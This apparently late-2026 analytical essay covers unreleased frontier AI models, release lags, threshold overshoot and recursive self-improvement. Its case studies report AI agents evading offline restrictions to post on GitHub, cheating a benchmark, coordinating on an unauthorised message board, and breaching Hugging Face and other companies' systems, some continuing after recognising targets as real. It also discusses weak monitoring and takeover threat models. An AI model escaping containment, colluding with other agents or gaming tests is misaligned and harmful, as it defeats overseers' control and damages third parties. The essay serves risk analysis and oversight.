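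In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling. thezvi recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published that month, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x.

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. Anthropic's August statement compared the pace of research with what it would be *without AI*, while METR's headline figure compares it with what it *used to be*. If METR is right about both the doubling and the 80%, AI's own contribution is the factor of 1.7 calculated above, and Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" was true. At the top of METR's range, where progress is three times as fast as before, the same 80% gives a factor of about 2.1, and the statement would be false. The published evidence doesn't show whether the company's factor is above or below 2. The speedup must also be "sustained", and one year of data that contains a large step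 is a short record for judging that.

Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than her colleagues' study. After reading it and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety framework, it looked to her as if the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed. Others were surprised that the study surprised people so much. thezvi made only minor changes to his views, and noted that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of just 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

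Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up the company's research by an amount that is hard to quantify. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster and so increase the risks METR is worried about. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands in relation to its policy.

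His argument about the roadmap is reasonable when applied to the causes of the acceleration, but weaker when applied to dates. A competitor learns little from the date Anthropic's staff began using a model, and outsiders need that date to calculate the gap.

### How large is Anthropic's gap?

Jacob Brinton used METR's chart to estimate that Anthropic's best internal model has been about 5 AECI points ahead of its best public one, on average. We can check this estimate by converting it to a lag. Five points is about two months of progress at 29 points a year, or four months at the earlier rate of about 15 points a year. Both are close to Anthropic's known release lags.

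The dates and scores for spring 2026 are public, so they provide a second check. The table below assumes that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 were exactly on Anthropic's old trend line, and that the version of Mythos Preview staff received in February was as good as the one Anthropic later scored.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Best public Claude model | Gap to Mythos Preview (AECI points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February to 16 April | 51 | Opus 4.6 | 8.1 |
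| 16 April to 28 May | 42 | Opus 4.7 | 4.5 |
| 28 May to 9 June | 12 | Opus 4.8 | 3.9 |

The average gap over the 105 days is about 6 points. If the gap was zero from the release of Opus 4.6 on 5 February until internal use began on 24 February, the average since 5 February is 5.2. Brinton's figure is consistent with both checks, although the second relies on a single episode. The February model may have been weaker than the table assumes, which would make the gap smaller. But the table also leaves out Mythos 5, which is stronger than Mythos Preview and which staff must have had for some time before its release on 9 June.

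Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 narrowed the gap to Mythos Preview but did not close it, so a company can release new models every few weeks and still have a much stronger one it hasn't released. The gap between Mythos Preview and the best public model from any developer was smaller and closed sooner. Using the outside estimate of 161 ECI points for Mythos Preview, that gap was nearly 5 points in late February, fell to about 2.4 after GPT-5.4 Pro came out in March, and closed when GPT-5.5 Pro came out in April.

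The average gap in the autumn of 2026 was probably more than 5 points. Model 2 finished training in July and was still unreleased on 5 November, at least three months later. If staff began using it soon after training and each newer model followed the same schedule, a three-month lag at 29 points a year would give an average gap of about 7 points. The evidence for a smaller gap is two comparisons dprkay drew from the same chart, in which internal models were less than 2 points better than public ones with the same dates.

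It is harder to say whether lags are growing. The lags of seven months for GPT-4, two to five for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three and a half for the Mythos class do not suggest a steady increase. But this list is biased towards short lags, because a model enters it only once it is released. Model 2's lag had not ended in November, and Mythos Preview's may never end. A fair average has to include such models, counted as "at least three months so far".

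The gap in points can grow even while the calendar lag shrinks. The seven months before GPT-4's release represented a little under 5 points of progress at the industry's rate at the time. The 15 weeks before Fable 5's release represented about 4 points at the industry's rate of 14 points a year, and more than 8 at Anthropic's recent rate on its own index. The two indexes have different scales, so the last figure is only roughly comparable. Even so, a company that took half as long to release a model as OpenAI did in 2023 could easily be hiding just as much progress.

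### OpenAI and Google

Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of OpenAI or Google, though METR has had access to both. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and gave each company a private report. METR was allowed to read the models' written reasoning, but the companies decided which of their non-public evidence it could publish. That work examined whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside a company. METR also announced in October that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. Neither project produced a public series of internal scores.

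The evidence for OpenAI is limited and indirect. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI tools were making research engineering about 1.6 times as fast at both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. This is an outsider's guess about research engineering alone, and the whole research process had presumably sped up less.

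Evidence about the dates is just as limited. The Decoder reported in late March that OpenAI had finished pretraining Spud, and GPT-5.5 came out about a month later. If Spud is GPT-5.5, OpenAI completed reinforcement learning, testing and internal use in not much more than a month, and the release lag was even shorter. At 14 points a year, a one-month lag hides only about 1.2 points.

OpenAI's pretraining figures allow for a much larger gap. At the recent rate of improvement, the future models on Pachocki's list are roughly five or six months ahead of the model that OpenAI used on open mathematics problems. If some of those future models were already in use inside the company, its staff had much more capable models than the list's other entries suggest, but if they were all only forecasts, the figures provide no evidence about the gap.

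Google is the hardest of the three to judge. It improved on its best public model only twice between July 2025 and June 2026, which could mean either slow internal progress or fast internal progress with long release lags. The dates when staff began using each internal model would show which explanation is right, but Google has not published them.

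## Judging when a step or a lag makes a crossing sharp

The argument for a sharp crossing is that harm depends on what a particular model can do, not on the industry average. Each developer's models improve in steps, and the developer fits its safeguards to the models it already has. The first model past a dangerous threshold may therefore exceed it by more than those safeguards can handle, even if the industry trend stays smooth.

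The harm a step does depends largely on its size relative to the margin in the safeguards. Even a small step can be dangerous if the safeguards have no margin.

### How well the premises hold

Particular models clearly matter more than averages. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes gradual growth in a skill from whether an AI can outwit people. In one of its examples, chess programs improved by about 50 Elo points a year, yet a grandmaster who expected to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90% of them ten years later.

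These figures are not quite consistent. Under the Elo formula, going from 90% to 10% takes about 760 points, which is 15 years of progress at 50 points a year. Steady progress can still reverse the result of a contest, but how suddenly depends on how fast the skill is rising.

The steps are real too, though they have been shrinking. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counts an average of 116 days between Anthropic's major models in 2024, 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first part of 2026. At 14 ECI points a year, progress over 29 days is about 1 point. But the count includes models weaker than Anthropic's best. The company's best score rose only about once every 52 days in the year to June 2026, by an average of 2.8 points each time.

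The premise about safeguards has less evidence. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that a company's safeguards may not suit its internal models if nobody has systematically tested what those models can do. The company may then discover problems only after something fails. The paper describes part of this as speculative because outsiders know little about internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds that staff may work with "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the public version's safety filters.

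Security against theft is probably the slowest safeguard to improve. The research organisation RAND defines five security levels, from stopping amateur hackers to stopping the most capable states. Google has described its Gemini 2.5 safeguards as in line with level two. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, point out that a company can't put strong security in place quickly, because it has to secure every supplier of its hardware and software. Security on the day of a crossing will therefore depend mostly on decisions the company made several models earlier.

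Other safeguards depend much less on the model. A spending limit enforced by a bank works equally well whether the AI improves a little or a lot. The premise is most convincing for refusal training and monitoring, which rely on knowing how a model behaves.

### How far a new model overshoots

Suppose a developer's previous model scores $P$ points and its new one scores $P + s$. A threshold $T$ lies somewhere between them, with an equal chance of being at any point. Then

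overshoot $= P + s - T$,

which is equally likely to be anything from zero to $s$. It averages $s/2$ and is never more than $s$. If the safeguards still work up to $m$ points past the threshold, and $m$ is smaller than $s$, the chance that the new model exceeds this margin is

$1 - m/s$.

On average, a 15-point step overshoots by 7.5 points and a 5-point step by 2.5 points. The larger step has a two-in-three chance of overshooting by more than the 5-point margin, which the smaller step can't do.

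Real steps vary in size, and a threshold is more likely to fall inside a large step than a small one, so the average overshoot is the sum of the squared steps divided by twice the sum of the steps. The table below applies this formula to the 30 steps that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took between May 2024 and June 2026, and to the 15 that raised the industry record.

| | Developers' own steps | Industry record steps |
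|---|---|---|
| Average step (ECI points) | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Average overshoot | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Chance of an overshoot above 2 points | 50% | 34% |
| Chance of an overshoot above 5 points | 12% | 7% |

The average overshoot is 2.5 points, which is only about two months of progress at 14 points a year. Half the average own step is less, at 1.6 points, because the seven steps of 5 points or more account for nearly half of the total rise and so raise the average overshoot. In the second half of this period, from July 2025, the average overshoot falls to 2.0 points, and only Google's Gemini 3 Pro could have overshot by more than 5.

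Large overshoots on a general index were therefore possible but unusual. A particular skill can improve more than the index, as Claude Mythos Preview's exploit writing did. The equal-chance assumption may also be wrong, because a developer that trains a model specifically to find software flaws might go well past a hacking threshold, and one that tests for the threshold during training could stop just after reaching it.

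### Two distances and the protections behind them

When developers stagger their releases, the previous model from the developer that crosses a threshold can be much further behind the new model than the best rival model is. In the earlier example, developers A, B and C release models that score 100, 105 and 110 points, four months apart, before A's next one scores 115. If the threshold is at 112, A crosses it first and overshoots it by 3 points. A's new model is 15 points ahead of its previous one but only 5 ahead of C's.

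How well A's safeguards work depends on the 15-point distance, because A's staff wrote their monitoring rules, trained refusals and learned what to watch for while using the 100-point model. C's experience with a 110-point model may help, but A doesn't have C's monitoring software or internal test results.

The protections outside A depend on the 5-point gap between A's new model and the 110-point model. Software maintainers, banks, police forces and regulators have already had to deal with the 110-point model, whoever made it. If it could find most of the software flaws that A's new model can, many of those flaws may already have patches.

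B and C cross the threshold later and overshoot it by more than A did. B releases a 120-point model, 8 points past the threshold, and C then releases a 125-point model, 13 points past it. Both companies' previous models were below the threshold. By then, the public has had A's model for months. In this example, outsiders are least prepared for the first crossing, although it has the smallest overshoot, while the last crossing puts the most strain on a company's own safeguards.

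### What a lag adds

Now suppose those dates are when each company's staff get the models, and the public gets them six months later. When A's staff receive the 115-point model in January, C's 110-point model is still internal, and the best public model is B's, at 105. The outside distance, from A's new model to the best public one, is then 10 points instead of 5.

The public gets C's model in March and A's in July. By July, B's staff have had their 120-point model for two months, so the best internal model is already 8 points past the threshold when outsiders first encounter the dangerous ability.

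People outside A don't know about the ability until July, so they can't respond to it before then. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies often fix problems in public products once users expose them, and that purely internal use removes this pressure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that if someone steals the model, outsiders will also struggle to judge what the thief can do with it.

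A developer can also use the lag to protect outsiders. Delaney and Acharya suggest treating it as an "adaptation buffer", during which security firms use the new model to find and fix flaws before attackers get access to it. Anthropic tried something similar with Project Glasswing.

How much a buffer helps depends on the field. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that in cybersecurity AI can speed up both attack and defence. In biology, AI might help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient. Three months of warning could therefore help a browser company a great deal but hardly help a vaccine manufacturer.

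### Warnings from weaker models

Critics can reply that a model just short of a threshold nearly has the dangerous ability, so its developer should see the crossing coming. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Christiano making this argument about the whole economy. He expects AI that could produce, say, 50% growth in world output to come before AI that could produce 100% growth, probably by years rather than months.

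Even the LessWrong essay's main example of suddenness supports this reply. The essay says that Anthropic's models went from somewhat useful for programming with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, to revolutionising it with Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later. Anthropic released three models in between, each of which beat its previous best score, so the change happened in several steps, even though it was sudden compared with the years of work before it.

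Many thresholds are also bands, within which a model succeeds only some of the time. For example, a model might complete an attack in 1 of 10 attempts, its successor in 5 and the next one in 9. If a band is $w$ points wide, a step of $s$ points has a $1 - w/s$ chance of skipping it completely, the same formula as for overshoot. Given the sizes of developers' own steps since May 2024, a developer would skip a 5-point band about one time in eight and a 2-point band half the time. Mythos Preview seems to have landed inside a band, since the first version AISI tested completed The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks, in only 3 of 10 attempts.

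Finally, a developer can test a model before training ends. If a training run brings a 15-point gain, testing five evenly spaced checkpoints, including the last, divides it into five increments of 3 points.

These are good replies, but they assume someone is measuring the right ability. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky's answer to Christiano is that progress may look gradual afterwards, once people know which metric to plot, even if it didn't look gradual at the time. The LessWrong essay likewise says there are probably dangerous abilities that nobody is tracking.

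The essay also describes a "last puzzle piece". Suppose an AI can do great harm only if it can copy itself out of its developer's computers, persuade people and carry out research. The last ability to arrive completes the set, and the longer it takes, the stronger the others will be by then. The essay concedes that separate arrivals would give people time to study each ability, but says they probably wouldn't know what to do with the information. That time is more useful than the essay suggests, because a developer that knows which ability is missing can test for it often and delay training it.

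Developers can also overlook warnings in tests they do run. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that standard tests recently failed to tell ordinary models from models that researchers had trained to pursue bad goals. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Software filters and summarises the flagged records first, so the 50 aren't a random sample, but a near miss could easily go unread.

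A developer that watches only for full automation of AI research can also miss a substantial speed-up before that point. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, because the survey behind it was weak evidence and the argument overlooked the chance of such a speed-up.

A warning doesn't help outsiders if the developer keeps it private. If the only model in the band is an unreleased checkpoint, A's staff may have months to prepare while outsiders still see a 10-point jump. The reply about warnings is therefore strongest for broad abilities that public models acquire in stages, such as programming, and much weaker for narrow abilities that first appear in an internal model.

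### Rivals a few weeks behind

If competitors match a new model within weeks, its developer can't use the advantage for long, and outsiders will soon have similar tools for defence. The record of early 2026 supports this for OpenAI and Anthropic, though Google was slower to catch up.

A company's close rivals may have unreleased models too. Three companies with similar unreleased models restrain one another, but the public is no better prepared than if only one company had such a model. Close rivals also don't narrow the gap between a company's old safeguards and its new model, and they may widen it if competition makes the company hurry.

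A lead of a few weeks could also become more valuable as progress speeds up. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* considers how long a lead must be to give one group a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), the ability to take over the world, whether or not it tries to. The essay finds it plausible that a 30-year technological lead was too short for a DSA during much of human history but has been long enough since the industrial revolution. It suggests that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough in a gradual AI takeoff, and conjectures that the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as progress accelerates.

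If so, another doubling of the pace would cut the lower figure from about 16 weeks to 8. This estimate is a guess based on very broad history. Even 8 weeks is longer than OpenAI needed to match Mythos Preview's general score. The reply about close rivals holds up reasonably well for world domination. But an automated attack on a hospital network might take only a few days, so a lead of a few weeks would be enough.

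### Time, access and scale

Months could pass between a model crossing a capability threshold and any harm, and people could use that time to respond. Someone with instructions for making a pathogen still needs a laboratory, materials and skill. A hacker still needs a target and a way in, and most criminals can't use a model at all before it is released.

Inside the developer, though, a new model may run in many copies and have access to company systems from its first day. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working on research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and by November OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. If a company switches this many agents to a new model, thousands of copies could cross the threshold together, some with permission to edit the company's code and run experiments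 on its computers.

Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched expert AI researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of such researchers. This estimate is of computing capacity and doesn't account for how much useful work there would be for so many copies.

So the need for time, access and scale gives considerable protection against biological attacks and misuse by outsiders. It gives much less against an AI that sabotages its developer's systems or attacks other networks from there. The protection against theft is somewhere in between. A thief has to break in first, but Delaney and Acharya point out that one who wants to reach the frontier, rather than follow it, has to steal a model soon after its training instead of waiting for its release.

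### When the hidden model speeds up its successors

During the lag, an unreleased model may also help its developer build a better successor, which may in turn help build another. If progress accelerates while the lag stays the same, the gap between the developer's internal and public models grows. The developer's lead over its rivals also grows if they don't get the same help.

This gives a company a reason to hold the model back, since selling it would speed up its competitors. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, and only 20% expected public release. One thought companies would distill such a model into cheaper ones and sell those instead. Others expected the need for revenue, leaks and the habit of boasting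 to work against keeping such models internal. Anthropic has written, in a passage that Pistillo and colleagues quote, that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself".

Whether the process sustains itself depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Chan and colleagues describe this with a number $r$, the returns to research effort, in the case where AI does all AI research. If $r$ is below 1, the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress fades. If $r$ is above 1, progress accelerates.

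Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9, though these are very uncertain. At those values, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it. But experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more, any of which could slow it.

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so a condition that covers partial automation is more useful for now. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, hold the number of people and the amount of computing power fixed. Acceleration then sustains itself if

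$a + bc > 1$.

Here $a$ is the percentage rise in the rate of algorithmic improvement when existing algorithms are 1% more efficient. It can be low or even negative, because people find the easy improvements first. The exponent $b$ is the percentage rise in that rate when AI is 1% more capable, and $c$ is the percentage rise in AI capability when algorithms are 1% more efficient. The product $bc$ therefore measures how strongly better algorithms speed up further algorithmic improvement by making AI more capable.

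Using existing data, they calculate that each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. A 5-point step would have to double productivity, but at 9% per point it would raise productivity by only about half. They stress that the 9% figure is uncertain and has been increasing. Chan and colleagues also judge that the gains are still too small to start an explosion but are probably getting close.

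A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% instead of 15%, the loop has about 60% of the necessary strength. If that stayed constant while staff and computing power kept growing as before, the pace of progress would eventually settle at $1/(1 - 0.6)$, or 2.5 times the pace without the loop. A doubling like the one METR estimated at Anthropic would therefore not show that the process had become self-sustaining.

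We can use the same numbers to estimate roughly how much one company could gain. Suppose every company was improving at 15 points a year, one now has a model 5 points better than its rivals', and the pace of improvement rises in proportion to research productivity. That company then improves at about 23 points a year. Its lead grows by less than a point after one month, and from 5 points to 7 after three. This estimate is optimistic because it ignores bottlenecks and the time it takes to train a successor. It suggests that a lead of a few weeks adds little at present, but a long lag matters much more.

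An acceleration might also be short or narrow. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of the training process until another part limits progress. For example, if the code that runs calculations on a chip is 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. Coding may be one such spurt. One commenter on an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR wrote that AI had let them test product ideas faster, but that they found good ones about as often as before. AI could also become much better at improving algorithms without improving as much in biology, where progress depends on slow experiments. The loop might then carry a developer past a threshold for automated research while its models' other abilities stay near the old trend.

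The gap can reinforce itself only if the hidden model speeds up whatever is slowing the research down, its developer has enough computing power to test the extra ideas, and the model stays ahead of what rivals use for long enough to improve a successor. The benefit can differ between developers. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that AI speeds up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and substantially more at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind.

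Company-wide averages may hide the start of the process. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people could remain involved in most of a company's research while AI leads every task in one line of it. They also cite an Anthropic report that Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions waiting for human input. Removing all that waiting would make the sessions up to five times as fast, so a company in a race has a strong incentive to drop human checks, perhaps just when it has a new model it doesn't yet understand.

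### A checklist for a claimed sharp crossing

1. Name the harm and the ability it requires. A high index score is not a threshold.
2. Find the date when staff first had broad access to the model, and use the same kind of date for every model in the comparison.
3. Measure the distance from the developer's own previous best model, and separately from the best model that outsiders had used by that date.
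4. Look for earlier models or checkpoints that had the ability part of the time. If there were any, find out who saw the results.
5. Compare the overshoot with what the safeguards can tolerate. If nobody has tested them on a stronger model, the margin is unknown, and the crossing may be sharp even if the step is small.
6. Use more than one measure. When Epoch AI tested four metrics for an acceleration, one of them showed none.
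7. Ask how many copies of the model ran during the lag, what they had access to, and whether defenders could use it.
8. If someone claims that the model sped up its successors, check that the pace rose after staff got access, and that extra computing power or a change in the benchmarks doesn't explain the rise.

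## Checking the argument against cases of unreleased models

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed enough about their unreleased models to test the argument for a sharp crossing against real events. An event supports the argument if an unreleased model did something the best public models could not, and outsiders found out only later. If a public model did much the same thing, the release lag hid little. Some incidents happened mainly because a developer failed to contain a model that was not unusually capable.

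### OpenAI's long-horizon model

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI had sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion paper. The same model had misbehaved by then, but the public learned this only on 20 July, from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

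OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and it was in limited use inside the company. Staff gave it a public benchmark where the goal is to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. They had told it to report the result only on the company's internal chat system. Instead, the model spent an hour getting past restrictions meant to keep it offline, then posted the result on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, following the benchmark's instructions for entrants. In another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and evaded a check that had blocked it.

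OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole session, since each action can look harmless alone. It then gave staff limited access again, several weeks before the public heard about any of this.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* puts the delay in disclosing the GitHub incident at ten weeks or more. So the model posted its result by about 11 May, when the best public models were GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI says earlier models gave up when they met the same barrier, but doesn't name them.

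The benchmark offers a partial comparison with a public model. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cite it. One of those came from Claude Opus 4.7, which Prime Intellect was testing on the benchmark. This shows that a public model could build on the discovery once it was online, but not whether Opus 4.7 could have made the discovery itself. Outsiders can check the submission and the citations, but they have to rely on OpenAI's account of how OpenAI's model behaved.

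The incident is good evidence that developers fit their safeguards to older models. Earlier models had stopped at the barrier, which made it look adequate, and OpenAI admits that its existing tests had not captured the new behaviour. The new model was more persistent, and a general index doesn't measure persistence. However, the harm was small, and the model was following a written instruction, although it was the wrong one.

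### The Hugging Face intrusion

From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for ways to cheat on the test, a benchmark called ExploitGym. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

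OpenAI changed its description of those models over the summer. It first named GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it said the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) then called the prototype "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol" and said it had driven most of the attack. Scale refers to size, so the prototype could still have been much better at hacking, but neither announcement gives a score that would show by how much.

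GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private test data into a public dataset. This doesn't prove that a model at the level of public ones could have led the intrusion, because the agents were sharing their discoveries and repeating an attack is much easier than inventing one.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they confirm that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers read the agents' written reasoning, but there was so much of it that they had to delegate much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. They did not check OpenAI's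 report. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the investigation to a short period around the attack.

The message board makes it harder to say which model crossed a threshold. Agents divided up the work and risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. A benchmark that tests agents in isolation would miss this. Hundreds of copies of a model may be able to do something dangerous that a single copy can't, even if the model is only a small step ahead of its predecessor.

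Poor containment also played a large part. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full hacking ability, and its monitors did not cover these tests. In later experiments, restoring the standard ChatGPT set-up made models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. These figures may be flattering because they come from OpenAI, which had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

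Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, during training. In late May, a team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who led the security response in July did not know how significant this was. Outsiders heard about these episodes on 5 August, twelve weeks after the first note, when OpenAI described them at a security conference.

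Still, the agents used software flaws that nobody knew about to get out of an environment that OpenAI had tested. A weaker model might well have stayed inside the same badly monitored environment. The intrusion needed both an unusually capable group of agents and a developer that was not watching them.

Release lag, as usually understood, also leaves out the time before staff begin using a model broadly. OpenAI started training the prototype in May or June, and the prototype attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing it. A rule that applies only once staff adopt a model for everyday work would have come too late.

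### Anthropic's three intrusions

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything.

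The intrusions happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The models used basic, well-known techniques to attack real companies, mostly believing that the companies were part of the exercise.

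Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one of the three models was an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend for general release. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then identified the company as real and stopped. Anthropic doesn't give a date for the intrusion, so we can't say exactly which public models to compare it with.

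Claude Opus 4.7, which the public could use, did more damage than the other model, Mythos 5. In what Anthropic calls the most serious of the three incidents, Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and several hundred rows of a company's data, and it carried on after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as the public Fable 5, uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

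The incidents therefore show poor containment rather than a hidden crossing of a capability threshold. Nothing suggests that the unreleased model had a new hacking ability, and it behaved better than the two older models, though Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from so few cases. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own account. When the company published the findings, it was still discussing an independent review with METR.

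### Mathematics from unreleased models

Outsiders can check a mathematical proof without access to the model that found it, so proofs are unusually good evidence of what an unreleased model can do.

On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing problems. An internal version of GPT-6 Astra had found these results a month before the model's release. The best public models at the time were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi points out that nobody outside the company knew how much better Astra was at mathematics than these public models. Willison (2026) adds that OpenAI did not say how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve.

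OpenAI supplied proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. But as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains, Lean can't confirm that the statement at the top of the file matches the famous problem, so someone has to compare the two. OpenAI's files listed the ten results as "agent-reviewed", and noze reported that peer review had not yet begun.

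OpenAI soon had a better model than Astra. On 8 September, five days after it began releasing Astra, the company announced a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes OpenAI as crediting a "next-generation model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". According to Hindustan Times, the solution covers a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Mathematicians working on closely related results accused OpenAI of trying to deny one of them credit, but an OpenAI researcher called the accusation false.

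On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Many include Lean proofs, but the company warned that the others could contain errors, so not all 722 are confirmed results. Astra was publicly available by then, but nothing OpenAI had released matched the model that wrote the manuscripts.

The most striking result is Anthropic's, on the Riemann hypothesis. This is the 1859 conjecture that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which would show how regularly the prime numbers are spread. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the proven minimum proportion of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two of the company's mathematicians checked that result.

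On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with an internal version of Claude. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives his timeline of the work, from October to 16 November. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its main library of mathematics certified the proof and its statement of the problem. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the formal proof is about 17 million lines long and that, according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, no human yet fully understands it. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis but not the broader version that Alpöge also claims to have proved. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, has not decided whether to award the prize.

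Independent experts have confirmed that an unreleased Claude helped produce an extraordinary result, but nobody has shown how far that model is ahead of the public ones. Showing this would require giving a public model the same help and amount of computing. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, which few outsiders could afford to do with any model. Alpöge steered Claude towards a promising approach, based on a 1969 proof of a similar statement, before Claude made the crucial advances. The change from a failed attempt in August to a proof in November could come from a better model, better guidance or more computing. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Alpöge's announcement did not say which version of Claude he had used.

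A proof in number theory is not dangerous either. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists lattice cryptography, the basis of some newer encryption methods, among the fields where Astra produced results. An unreleased model that could break widely used encryption would have crossed a threshold, but nobody has reported one.

### What OpenAI did with Astra before its release

Staff at OpenAI had a version of Astra by 1 August at the latest, so its release lag was at least a month. On 5 September, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, the company's programming product, wrote that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He said productivity had jumped so much that his team had moved some plans forward by six months and would ship the results at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, instead of in mid-2027.

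The claim is plausible but hard to use as evidence. It comes from a manager promoting a new model, and it concerns only "some" product plans. A team can bring a product plan forward because it dropped other work or because the original schedule was generous. As with the staff polls at Anthropic, a gain in one team's productivity doesn't mean research as a whole sped up as much.

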